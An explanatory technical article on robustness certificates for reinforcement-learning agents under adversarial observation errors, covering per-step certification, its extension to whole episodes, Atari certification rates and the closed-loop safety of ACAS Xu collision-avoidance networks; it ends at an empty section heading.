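# What per-step robustness certificates leave uncovered in the safety of whole trajectories

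## What does a per-step certificate guarantee?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent usually chooses its actions with a neural network, and a tiny, well-chosen change to the network's input can change its output completely. Since about 2019, researchers have developed certificates for such agents, which are mathematical proofs that no input error below a stated size can have that effect at a given moment. But an agent has to be safe for a whole run, as a car has to avoid a crash at every point of the drive. Whether proofs about single moments together guarantee a safe run depends on what each proof covers.

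### States, policies and trajectories

Suppose a car is driving on a motorway with adaptive cruise control. Its state s is the true situation at one instant, which consists of the gap to the vehicle ahead, say 40 metres, and the speeds of both vehicles. The observation is the radar's reading, perhaps 40.3 metres. A policy π is the rule that turns an observation into an action, which may be a choice from a short list (brake, hold, accelerate) or a number, such as an acceleration in metres per second squared. The transition kernel gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action. Here it reflects both the physics of the car and the habits of the driver in front. Each action affects the next radar reading, so the policy and environment form a closed loop. The resulting sequence of true states is the trajectory.

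Trajectories are commonly judged by their return or against a safety specification. The return is the total reward, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. A safety specification is a condition on the true states, for example that the gap never reaches zero. A policy can earn a high return and still violate the specification, because the designer chooses what the reward measures. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to avoid pedestrians in a simulator that gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.25 for a collision. Ignoring discounting, a policy that reaches its goal on nine trips in ten and collides on the tenth would average 0.875 out of a possible 1, a respectable return for a policy with a very poor collision record.

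### The threat model

Most work on certificates assumes an adversary who can falsify what the agent observes but cannot directly change the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of this setting. At each step, the adversary replaces the true state s with some ŝ from an allowed set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on s and that action, so the false observation can cause harm only through what the agent does. The paper's example is a car that navigates by GPS, receives a slightly wrong position, steers as if that position were correct and hits a wall.

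In their experiments, B(s) is a norm ball containing every ŝ whose coordinates each differ from those of the true state s by at most ε (‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε). A single ε works well for images, where every pixel has the same scale, but poorly for a state that mixes metres, angles and torques. Everett and colleagues therefore give each coordinate its own limit, and in the pedestrian task they perturb only the measured position of the other agent.

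The limit ε is a per-step budget, so the adversary can choose a new error of up to ε at every step, however large the earlier errors were. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) also leave the true state untouched but set one episode budget for all the perturbations together.

A per-step certificate covers every point of B(s), so it holds whether the error comes from an attacker with full knowledge of the network or a badly calibrated radar, provided the error stays inside the ball. Ordinary noise can fall outside it. For Gaussian error, which has no upper limit, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε at two standard deviations of the sensor's error, which leaves about 5% of readings outside the proof.

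### Three kinds of guarantee

The simplest certificate is the action-invariance certificate, which applies when the agent chooses from a finite list of actions. Such agents often use a Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return Q(s, a) from taking each action a in state s and continuing from there. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate, a\*. The certificate holds at s if a\* keeps the highest estimate for every ŝ in B(s). To prove this, Zhang and colleagues compute an upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) over B(s) for each other action a. If none of these bounds is above zero, no other action can have a higher estimate than a\*, so the policy's action cannot change.

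An agent can run the same check while it operates, even though it knows only the observation ŝ. The true state lies within the ball of radius ε around ŝ, so if the action is constant over that ball, the agent has taken the action it would have taken with perfect sensors.

Requiring the action to stay exactly the same is too strict for continuous actions, since almost any change in the reading will change the commanded acceleration a little. Zhang and colleagues instead use a weaker action-deviation certificate, a number η such that ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ η for all ŝ in B(s). For the cruise control, it might guarantee that no radar error up to half a metre changes the commanded acceleration by more than 0.2 m/s². Whether 0.2 m/s² matters depends on the car and the road, and the certificate contains no information about either. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of deriving a reward bound from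 the action bound to future work, arguing that real dynamics are usually too complex to bound.

The third kind was developed because a controller has to act at every step. Telling an image classifier's user that an output is unreliable may be useful in itself, but a warning alone doesn't determine which action a controller should take. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) proposed CARRL, a method that picks the action as well as certifying it. For each action, CARRL computes a lower bound on the network's value over all states within ε of the observation, then takes the action with the highest lower bound. In the video game Pong, against an adversary that draws the ball a few pixels lower than it is, the sensible result is to place the paddle in the middle of the ball's possible positions.

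CARRL's certificate concerns the quality of the chosen action, which need not be the one that the agent would have taken on a clean observation. In the 2020 version, Everett and colleagues prove that at the unknown true state the value of this action falls short of the best action's value by at most

max over a of Q_u(ŝ, a) − Q_l(ŝ, chosen action),

where Q_u and Q_l are the upper and lower bounds over the ball. In practice the rule helped a good deal. On cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, an adversarial perturbation of 0.075 cut an ordinary agent's score from 200 to 105, and CARRL with its own ε set to 0.1 brought it back to 200.

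### Why a bound on Q is not a bound on the return

The values in CARRL's certificate are outputs of the network. For their guarantees, Everett and colleagues assume that training has converged to the optimal value function, Q\*, though they acknowledge that in practice it does not converge exactly. If the network's error never exceeded some α, one could widen the bounds by α on each side. But finding such an α requires a guarantee of how well training has converged, which they call a major open problem.

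The CARRL paper's own experiments show the assumption failing. Raising CARRL's ε in the pedestrian task reduced collisions under attack, but beyond about 0.2 the reward dropped sharply, and at 2.0 the agent ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Part of the paper's explanation is that very cautious actions carry the agent into positions unlike anything in its training, where the network's value estimates mean little. The lower bounds on those estimates were still correct, but the estimates themselves were bad.

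Even a network that learned Q\* exactly would not fully close the gap. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, on correct observations. If the adversary falsifies the next observation too, the agent may do worse than Q\* at every state it visits. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal on clean observations earns nothing once an adversary shows it the wrong states, while a random policy still collects reward. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022) similarly object that CARRL essentially guarantees the stability of the network's approximate value at each step, whereas the quantity of interest is the expected true reward. Much of the later certification work has addressed that quantity. In their 2026 review of the field, Li and colleagues describe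 existing methods as mainly concerned with lower bounds on expected cumulative reward.

### Computing a certificate

All three guarantees usually cover infinitely many possible observations, so testing examples one by one cannot establish them unless the allowed errors are few enough to list, as with whole-pixel shifts of the ball in Pong. Two families of methods can establish these guarantees without testing every observation.

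Bound propagation starts with the interval of possible values for each input and passes it through the network layer by layer, so the range computed at each layer contains every value that could occur there. Nonlinear units make this difficult. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the incoming range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is linear over that range and can be handled without losing precision. If the range straddles zero, an exact analysis has to treat the two cases separately. Finding the exact output range of a whole network is an NP-complete problem, so the time it takes can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

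The fast methods therefore replace the ReLU's bent line with two straight ones, one above and one below. For an incoming range from −1 to 3, Everett and colleagues use a lower line of slope 3/4, which allows an output of −0.75 even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This looseness carries into later layers and grows with ε. In one of their examples, with a large ε, the lowest value they found by dense sampling was 0.3, while the guaranteed lower bound was 0.16. When ε was below 0.1, the looseness hardly affected behaviour, and CARRL chose the same action as a slower, tighter method more than 99% of the time. The bounds are also quick to compute, with each cartpole decision taking 0.68 milliseconds against 0.24 for the plain network, although that network had only two layers of four units.

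Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. A smoothed policy adds random noise to each observation before acting; for a per-step certificate it does so many times over and takes the action that comes out best on average. Averaging over noise blurs the sharp edges that small perturbations exploit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed for classifiers that Gaussian noise gives provable robustness within an ℓ2 ball, where the size of an error is its ordinary Euclidean length. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most likely outputs have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius, as *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) restates it, is

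R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

with Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 this gives about 0.64. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, carried the idea over to Q-networks by putting averaged action values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, in place of the probabilities.

Smoothing scales to large networks, but its certificate has conditions of its own. The certificate covers only the smoothed policy, so it doesn't apply if an engineer deploys the network without smoothing. The averages are estimated from a finite number of noise samples, so the certificate holds at a chosen confidence level, not with certainty. An ℓ2 radius can also allow less change per pixel than its size suggests. The Pong agent of Everett and colleagues takes 84 × 84 × 4 numbers as input. If all of them change equally, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 allows each to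 change by only about 0.0038, slightly less than one grey level out of 255.

### What a failed certificate means

A small example shows how much can depend on the method. Suppose that the observation is a single number x, that the true value is 0, and that the network's values for two actions are

Q₁ = 3 + x and Q₂ = 1 + 2x.

At x = 0, Q₁ = 3 and Q₂ = 1, so the agent prefers action 1. If x is off by up to ε and the certifier bounds each value separately, its lower bound on Q₁ is 3 − ε and its upper bound on Q₂ is 1 + 2ε. Action 1 is guaranteed to remain preferred as long as 3 − ε > 1 + 2ε, or ε < 2/3, so the certified radius is 2/3.

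But Q₁ is lowest at x = −ε and Q₂ is highest at x = +ε, so the two extremes never occur together. The difference Q₁ − Q₂ is 2 − x, which stays positive until x reaches 2, so the exact radius is 2, three times what the separate intervals certify. Bounding the difference directly recovers the full radius, which is why Zhang and colleagues work with differences. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal et al., 2018) does the same by folding a network's last linear layer into the property to be proved. CARRL's certificate is also loose on this example. At ε = 1 it allows for a shortfall of up to 2 (an upper bound of 4 less a lower bound of 2), although action 1 is the best action throughout the ball, so the real shortfall is zero.

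Such methods are sound but not complete. Any certificate they issue is true, but when they issue none, the state may be fragile or the bounds may just be loose. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one Pong agent kept the maximum score of 21 under attack even though the certifier could not certify any of its actions. This does not prove the agent robust, since a stronger attack might have succeeded, and some actions may have changed without costing a point. Still, a certification rate of zero does not measure how easily an agent fails.

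A successful certificate holds for one state, one norm ball, one step and one policy output. Any claim about the safety of a whole episode has to change at least one of these four.

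## When do per-step certificates cover a whole episode?

The most direct way to get from one step to a whole episode is to have a certificate at every step. For a policy that chooses from a finite list of actions, this is enough, provided that the adversary can change only the observations and the policy reacts only to the current one. (If the policy has a memory, a false reading can stay in it and affect later actions.)

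### Proof by induction

In a deterministic environment, the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). When a deterministic policy π runs in such an environment without interference, it produces a clean trajectory of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If an action-invariance certificate for errors up to ε holds at each of these states, an adversary who falsifies every observation by up to ε cannot change the trajectory.

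At step 0, both runs are in s₀, because the adversary can change the reading but not the true state. Now suppose that both runs are in the same state sₜ at step t. The adversary shows the agent some ŝ from the ball B(sₜ). The certificate at sₜ covers every point of that ball, so π(ŝ) = π(sₜ). The environment therefore receives the same action in the same state and moves to the same next state:

f(sₜ, π(ŝ)) = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)) = sₜ₊₁.

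The same reasoning then applies to step t + 1, and so on to the end of the episode.

Drift is zero at every step, so nothing accumulates, however long the episode is. The return equals the clean return, and the attacked run violates the safety specification only if the clean run does. An adversary who remembers every earlier step and plans ahead gains nothing, because the certificate holds for every point in the ball. The proof needs certificates only for the states that the clean run visits.

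Wu and colleagues state the condition in terms of certified radii. In a deterministic environment, the return stays the same as long as ε is below the smallest radius along the trajectory, regardless of the average. If 199 steps have a radius of 1 and one step has a radius of 0.01, the guarantee for the episode holds only for ε below 0.01.

An agent under attack doesn't see the clean states, so it has to check whether its action is constant over the ball of radius ε around each observation. If this check succeeds at every step, the same induction shows, after the fact, that the attack had no effect. To guarantee in advance that every check will succeed, the action has to be constant within 2ε of each clean state, because the observation can lie ε away from the true state and the ball around it extends another ε.

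### Random environments

Most environments are partly random. On the motorway, for example, the driver ahead may or may not brake. Let wₜ denote the random events between steps t and t + 1, so that sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ). If a clean run and an attacked run share the same random events, the environment is deterministic given those events, and the proof works as before. It holds even if the adversary knows the whole sequence of random events, as long as it cannot alter them.

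In a simulator, one can make this comparison directly. The Atari games that Wu and colleagues use take all their randomness from a seed set at the start of the episode, so one can replay an episode with and without an attack. Nobody can replay real traffic, but the argument still gives a statement about probabilities. Let p be the probability that a clean episode has a certificate at every step. An attacked episode can violate the safety specification only if the clean episode with the same chance events also violates it, or if that clean episode contains an uncertified step. Therefore

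P(violation under attack) ≤ P(violation without attack) + (1 − p).

With a clean collision rate of 0.1% and p = 98%, the collision rate under attack is at most 2.1%.

An engineer has to estimate p from sampled episodes, and a small sample supports only a weak claim. If all n independent episodes are fully certified, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.05^(1/n). This lower bound is 74% for ten episodes, the number over which Wu and colleagues average their per-step results, and 94% for fifty. Reaching 99% takes 299 episodes without a single uncertified step. The bound holds only for the distribution of starting states and traffic that the sample came from. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) raise a related concern in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. They consider it misleading to call their training method, RADIAL, a certified defence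 because such training provides no certificates on unseen data.

### The first uncertified step

Suppose the certificate first fails at step k. The attacked run is identical to the clean one up to and including sₖ. There the adversary may be able to change the action, and the next state may then differ from sₖ₊₁. If it does, the certificate at sₖ₊₁ is still true, but it covers observations near a state the agent is not in. If only the third step of a 200-step episode is uncertified, 99.5% of the steps have certificates, but one changed action can make 197 of those certificates irrelevant. They become useful again only if the attacked run returns to a state where one of them holds.

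This is why Kumar and colleagues object to deriving a guarantee on the total reward from per-step guarantees. If one step fails, they argue, the reward certificate becomes either vacuous or impractical to compute. Computing it means following every trajectory that the changed actions could lead to, as Wu and colleagues do with a tree search whose computation can grow exponentially.

The guarantee still holds for the steps before the break at step k. If every reward lies between 0 and R, the attack can reduce the return by at most the discounted rewards from step k onwards, which total at most γᵏR/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100R, and the possible loss is 99R if k = 1 but only about 13R if k = 200. This bound helps less with a safety specification, because a collision at step 201 still violates it.

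A theorem by Zhang and colleagues shows how abrupt the break can be. Whatever the dynamics, the best adversary can lower the expected return by at most

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D,

where R is now the largest absolute reward. D measures how much the policy's action probabilities can differ between a true state and an observation in its ball, taking the worst case over all states. For a deterministic choice from a list, D is 0 if no action can ever change and 1 if a single action can change in a single state. At γ = 0.99 the bound then jumps from 0 to about 19,800R, although no return can exceed 100R. The theorem remains true, but it no longer rules anything out.

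Ordinary training may also fail to protect the states that certificates leave uncovered. According to *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022), conventional learning under a safety constraint avoids violations only on the nominal, unperturbed sequence of states. An attack can thus lead the agent to states where it has no certificate and where training has not enforced the constraint.

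### How researchers measure certification

Zhang and colleagues report an action certification rate, which is the share of an agent's actions over 50 episodes that no perturbation within ε can change. They use four Atari games and set ε to 1/255, or one grey level per pixel. An ordinary Q-network has a rate of zero on all four. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same measure to compare their RADIAL agents with SA-DQN, the Q-network that Zhang and colleagues trained to keep its preferred action stable.

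| Game | Agent | Certification rate | Score, no attack | Score under attack | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 99.8% | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.25 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 100% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 89.4% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 97.6% | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,196.5 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 98.1% | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 |
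| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 60.2% | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 99.4% | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

The scores are averages over 20 runs, all at ε = 1/255. The attack is projected gradient descent, which adjusts the image in ten small steps to make the agent change its action. The last column is computed from certified bounds instead of an attack. At each step of the episode, Oikarinen and colleagues use the bounds to list the actions that some perturbation might produce, then make the agent take the one with the lowest estimated value. The resulting score can be too pessimistic, because loose bounds include actions that no real perturbation would cause, or too optimistic, because the worst action at one step may not belong to the worst sequence.

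SA-DQN's results on Freeway match the induction. When every action is certified, it scores 30.0 in all three columns. At 5/255, well beyond what the certificates cover, its score under attack falls to 27.65.

A high rate doesn't imply a good policy, though. An earlier variant of RADIAL-DQN also reached 100% on Freeway and scored 21.75 both with no attack and at every attack strength up to 5/255, a pattern that a policy ignoring the screen would also produce.

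Wu and colleagues compute a certified radius at every step, rather than a yes or no at one value of ε. They follow each agent for 500 steps on Atari, 200 on cartpole and 30 on a simulated motorway, and average the action values over 10,000 noisy copies of each observation. Their certified ratio is the share of steps whose radius is at least a chosen r. On Freeway, the RADIAL agent reached a radius of 1.6 with noise of standard deviation 1. Agents trained by Zhang and colleagues' method exceeded 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and their clean scores did not fall. An ordinary agent's radius stayed low however much noise Wu and colleagues added.

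These are ℓ2 radii, so they need converting before they can be compared with the rates in the table. Oikarinen and colleagues use images of 84 × 84 pixels. Changing every pixel by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 84/255, or about 0.33. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.6 around such an image therefore contains every perturbation covered by the action certification rate, although the radius applies to the smoothed policy, not the original network.

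On Pong the radii are smaller, and they rise and fall with each rally. The radius is low while a new ball flies towards the opponent, climbs once the opponent has returned it, is highest around the agent's own hit, and drops when the opponent misses. This happens because the radius is calculated from the gap between the values of the two best actions. That gap is small while the ball is far away, since any movement of the paddle is then about as good as any other.

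Smoothing also weakens the guarantee over a whole episode, because each radius holds only with a stated confidence. Wu and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error per state, and for their tree search they give the joint confidence over N attackable states as 0.95^N. They expect N to be small in practice, but if an adversary perturbs every step of a 200-step episode, the joint confidence falls to 0.004%. The true confidence is probably much higher, since the inequality behind the 5% is conservative. Allowing a 0.01% chance of error per state would keep the joint confidence at 95% over 500 states, and would need only about three times as many noise samples for the same precision. On their machines, the original 10,000 samples already took two to nine seconds per state.

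### From rates to episodes

A certification rate of 99% sounds nearly complete. What it means for episodes depends on where the remaining 1% of steps fall.

If each step independently has a 99% chance of being certified, a 200-step episode is fully certified with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. For 1,000 steps, the probability is 0.004%. If all the uncertified steps fall in one episode out of ten, the other nine are fully certified, so the induction covers 90% of episodes. If one uncertified step occurs at the same point in every 100-step rally, 99% of steps are still certified, but no 200-step episode is fully certified.

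More generally, if a fraction q of steps is certified and each episode has T steps, the share of fully certified episodes can lie anywhere between 1 − T(1 − q), or 0 if that is negative, and q. For q = 99% and T = 200, that is anywhere from 0% to 99%. To guarantee that 99% of 1,000-step episodes are fully certified, however the uncertified steps are distributed, q has to be at least 99.999%. A table with three decimals cannot show whether a method reaches that rate, because a printed 1.000 may stand for 0.9995. If steps were independent, a rate of 0.9995 would leave only 61% of 1,000-step episodes fully certified.

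Uncertified steps are unlikely to be independent in practice. Consecutive frames look alike, so uncertified steps probably cluster, which leaves more episodes fully certified than if the same number of steps were scattered. In Pong, however, the certified radius drops in every rally and so in every episode, which suggests that clustering may not increase the number of fully certified episodes there. Anyone who has computed a certification rate already has the data to calculate the share of fully certified episodes, and could report both.

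### Does a higher rate mean fewer failures?

The induction applies only when every step has a certificate. When fewer steps are certified, published outcomes differ widely even at similar certification rates. The Pong agent that kept a perfect score with no certified actions was a version of SA-DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained against attacks found by gradient search, without certified bounds. Trained the same way, SA-DQN also had a certification rate of zero on the other three games, but under attack it lost 19% of its score on BankHeist, 30% on Freeway and 40% on RoadRunner. Ordinary Q-networks, also with a rate of zero, lost every point on Pong and Freeway.

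Intermediate rates are no easier to interpret. SA-DQN has a rate of 60.2% on RoadRunner and a greedy worst case of zero. RADIAL-A3C, which is trained with a different learning algorithm, has a rate of 75.5% on Pong and a perfect greedy worst case of 21. The comparison is loose because the games differ, but the Pong result fits Wu and colleagues' finding about the radii, since many of the uncertified steps may come while the ball is far away. RADIAL's training encourages this because it penalises a possible change of action in proportion to the difference in estimated value, which allows uncertified steps where two actions seem equally good.

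Oikarinen and colleagues tested the link directly, on a small scale. They ran RADIAL-DQN for the first 80 steps of Freeway, 20 times at each of several perturbation sizes. For each run, they searched all the action sequences that the bounds could not rule out and checked whether every one scored the first point. The greedy worst case matched this exhaustive result on every episode at three perturbation sizes, and on 37 of 40 episodes across two others. The action certification rate tracked the exhaustive result less closely. Their explanation is that changing one early action can put the agent on an entirely different trajectory, so a high rate does not guarantee a high reward.

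This is evidence against relying on the rate, but it comes from one agent, one game and a very short horizon. The paper's weaker argument is that SA-DQN has the higher rates on Freeway and Pong while RADIAL-DQN has the better results. On Freeway, RADIAL-DQN scores about three points more even without an attack, so its lead under attack mostly reflects a better policy. On Pong, both agents have perfect scores at 1/255, and the difference appears only at 5/255, a perturbation size that the rates don't cover.

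A proper test would compare many policies on the same task, trained with different methods and random seeds, at a value of ε where their certification rates differ widely. Each policy would first run the same few hundred seeded episodes without an attack, to record which steps have a certificate, when the first uncertified step occurs, and how much the policy's value estimates differ between the actions that remain possible at each step. The same episodes would then be repeated under attack to count violations of the safety specification.

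The attack has to be designed to cause failure. The attack in the table is designed only to change the action, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that it sometimes raises the score. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best adversary against a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so one could train an attacker for each policy.

The analysis would test whether the rate still predicts failures among policies with similar clean performance, and whether the position of the gaps predicts them better. Fully certified episodes provide a check on the experiment. If the certificates are exact, the induction rules out failures that occur in these episodes only under attack, so any such failure would mean the code has an error.

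## Is an unchanged action a safe action?

Certifying every step of an episode can guarantee that the attacked run is identical to the clean one, but not that the clean run is safe. If the policy takes a bad action on a correct observation, an action-invariance certificate guarantees that it takes the same bad action under attack.

### Four cases

An observation error can change the action or leave it unchanged, and in either case the resulting action can be safe or unsafe. In the Pong examples, a lost point counts as a violation of the safety specification.

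| | Resulting action is safe | Resulting action is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Action unchanged | The radar is 0.3 metres off, and the car brakes behind a slowing lorry, as it would have done with a perfect reading. | A collision avoidance system turns an aircraft into another's path, as it would have done with perfect sensors. |
| Action changed | A Pong agent moves its paddle down instead of up while the ball flies towards the opponent. | A Pong agent moves its paddle down instead of up as the ball arrives, and misses it. |

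An action-invariance certificate rules out the lower row, whereas a safety specification rules out the right-hand column.

Both Pong cases come from Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, does the agent no harm. At step 84, a perturbation changes the agent's action from "up" to "down", and the agent loses the point. They used this difference to design an attack that perturbs the observation only when the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. In five Atari games, it reduced the agents' reward as much as an attack on every step, with about a quarter as many perturbations.

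Some changes of action have no effect. In the Pong task of Everett and colleagues, four of the six actions do nothing, so an error that switches the agent from one of these to another defeats the certificate but doesn't affect the game. A change can also save the point, as when CARRL positions the paddle cautiously.

### Collisions with perfect sensors

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gives a real example of an unchanged action that is unsafe. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in tables that take more than 2 GB, too much for older avionics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that 45 small neural networks can approximate the tables in about 3 MB. Each network receives the distance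 to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs.

These networks became a standard test for verification tools, but mostly for properties of a single output. One such property requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the original ten properties, four of them on all 45 networks and six on one network each, and none covers what happens after the turn.

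Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under assumptions that all favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Each encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just out of the system's range. Bak and Tran count a collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

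Their method, backward reachability, starts from the collisions and works back in time:

1. Divide all possible collision states into small cells by relative position, heading, the two speeds and the last advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For one cell, compute where the aircraft must have been a second earlier, given the advisory in force. At a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so this calculation is exact.
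3. Check whether the networks would have issued that advisory there. Bak and Tran round every state to a grid before it enters a network, so they need to run the networks on only finitely many points. They discard the points where the advisory would have been different.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the states that remain, one second further back each time. If none remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found the start of an encounter that ends in a collision.
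5. Replay that encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, make the grid finer and search again.

The search usually found collisions within a minute, and the original networks reproduced them. In one encounter, an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second meets an intruder flying at 1,113. The network commands a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and keeps commanding right turns for 56 seconds, by which time the two aircraft are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that the system may need a longer range or an advisory that forbids turning.

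In another encounter, a fast intruder approaches from behind, and the slower aircraft is already moving clear of its path. Given the initial positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the two would have passed more than 4,200 feet apart if neither had turned. Instead, the network commands right turns for 54 seconds, which bring the aircraft back to within 254 feet of the intruder.

The observation error in these encounters is zero, so every action is the one the policy takes on a correct observation. If an action-invariance certificate also held at every step of the second encounter, then by the induction, no sensor error within the certified radius could prevent the collision.

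A third encounter shows a problem with the norm ball itself. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the value of its bearing jumps from −180° to 180°. As this happens, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause of the collision. A norm ball of radius 1° around −179.9° doesn't contain 179.9°, although the two bearings are only 0.2° apart. A certificate would miss the flip unless the certifier treated −180° and 180° as the same bearing.

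Such collisions are rare. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at equal altitude, drawn uniformly from the operating range, about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. Simulation missed the more extreme cases. In 150 million of these runs, the fastest aircraft to suffer a collision was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882.

Bak and Tran could not complete the full proof, so they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They then checked 3.7 million cells in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The original networks still allow a collision at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

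The proof also holds only for the system that rounds its inputs, so an operator who relies on it must deploy the rounding too. It checks for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross a circle 1,000 feet wide in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that known methods can extend the analysis to continuous time.

Earlier proofs were more favourable. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved closed-loop safety for similar networks under bounded aircraft dynamics, but found that wider bounds could lead to unsafe encounters. Their horizontal analysis fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. At those speeds, Bak and Tran's own method also proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, again with rounded inputs. Whether the same networks pass can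 therefore depend on which encounters the specification includes.

### Safe-action certificates

A certificate could instead allow the action to change but restrict what it can change to. Let A_safe(s) be the set of actions that keep the true state safe. A safe-action certificate holds at s if

π(ŝ) ∈ A_safe(s) for every ŝ in B(s).

A state can satisfy the safety specification even when a later violation is unavoidable. For example, a car five metres behind a lorry and closing at 20 m/s has not crashed, but no action can prevent the crash. Keeping the state safe therefore means keeping it in a set V, where every state satisfies the specification and has at least one action that is sure to lead to a state in V. A_safe(s) is the set of actions that are sure to lead from s to a state in V.

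If the episode starts in V and a safe-action certificate holds at every state in V, the attacked run never leaves V, which makes V a robust invariant set. The proof is again by induction, but the attacked run no longer has to match the clean one. It may reach states in V that the clean run never visits, so certificates for the clean run's states are no longer enough.

The network alone does not determine A_safe. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind a lorry, closing at 20 m/s, and chooses once a second whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. On a dry road it brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres to match the lorry's speed. Braking now avoids a crash, but holding for one second leaves only 20 metres, so A_safe contains only "brake". On a wet road it brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 50 metres, so A_safe is empty. If the specification requires a gap of at least 10 metres, A_safe is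 empty on the dry road too. The network and all its action-invariance certificates are the same in these three cases.

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) constructed such sets in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* for a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They call an advisory "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it until the next decision and still avoid the intruder by then following the strongest advisory available. To calculate this, they needed the dimensions of the collision zone around the aircraft and the acceleration with which a pilot responds to each advisory. They then used a verification tool to search for states in which the network issues an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. The tool found 3,957 such states, of which 2,605 involved "clear of conflict", the advisory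 that requires no manoeuvre.

Many of the others lay where the region requiring a climb touches the region requiring a descent. To pass, the network would have to switch between the two at exactly the right point, which Julian and colleagues consider too strict a requirement for any network.

If observation errors can be as large as ε, two true states less than 2ε apart can produce the same observation, and the policy then takes the same action in both. If only climbing is safe in one state and only descending is safe in the other, no deterministic policy can have a safe-action certificate at both. Better training cannot remove this limit, but a better sensor or an earlier manoeuvre might.

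A check of single steps can still prove safety for an unlimited time if it checks the right property. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a set of permitted actions that earlier work had proved safe for the physical system. They verify that the network's action belongs to this set in every relevant state. For climb and descend networks with an intruder in level flight, the check succeeded after two of the eight possible previous advisories and failed after the other six. In one failure, the network reverses a climb into a descent, and the aircraft collide six seconds later. The successful proofs leave out "clear of conflict", the advisory behind most of Julian and colleagues' counterexamples, and they assume exact inputs. To cover observation errors, the same check would have to hold for every ŝ in B(s).

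### Certifying safety with a simulator

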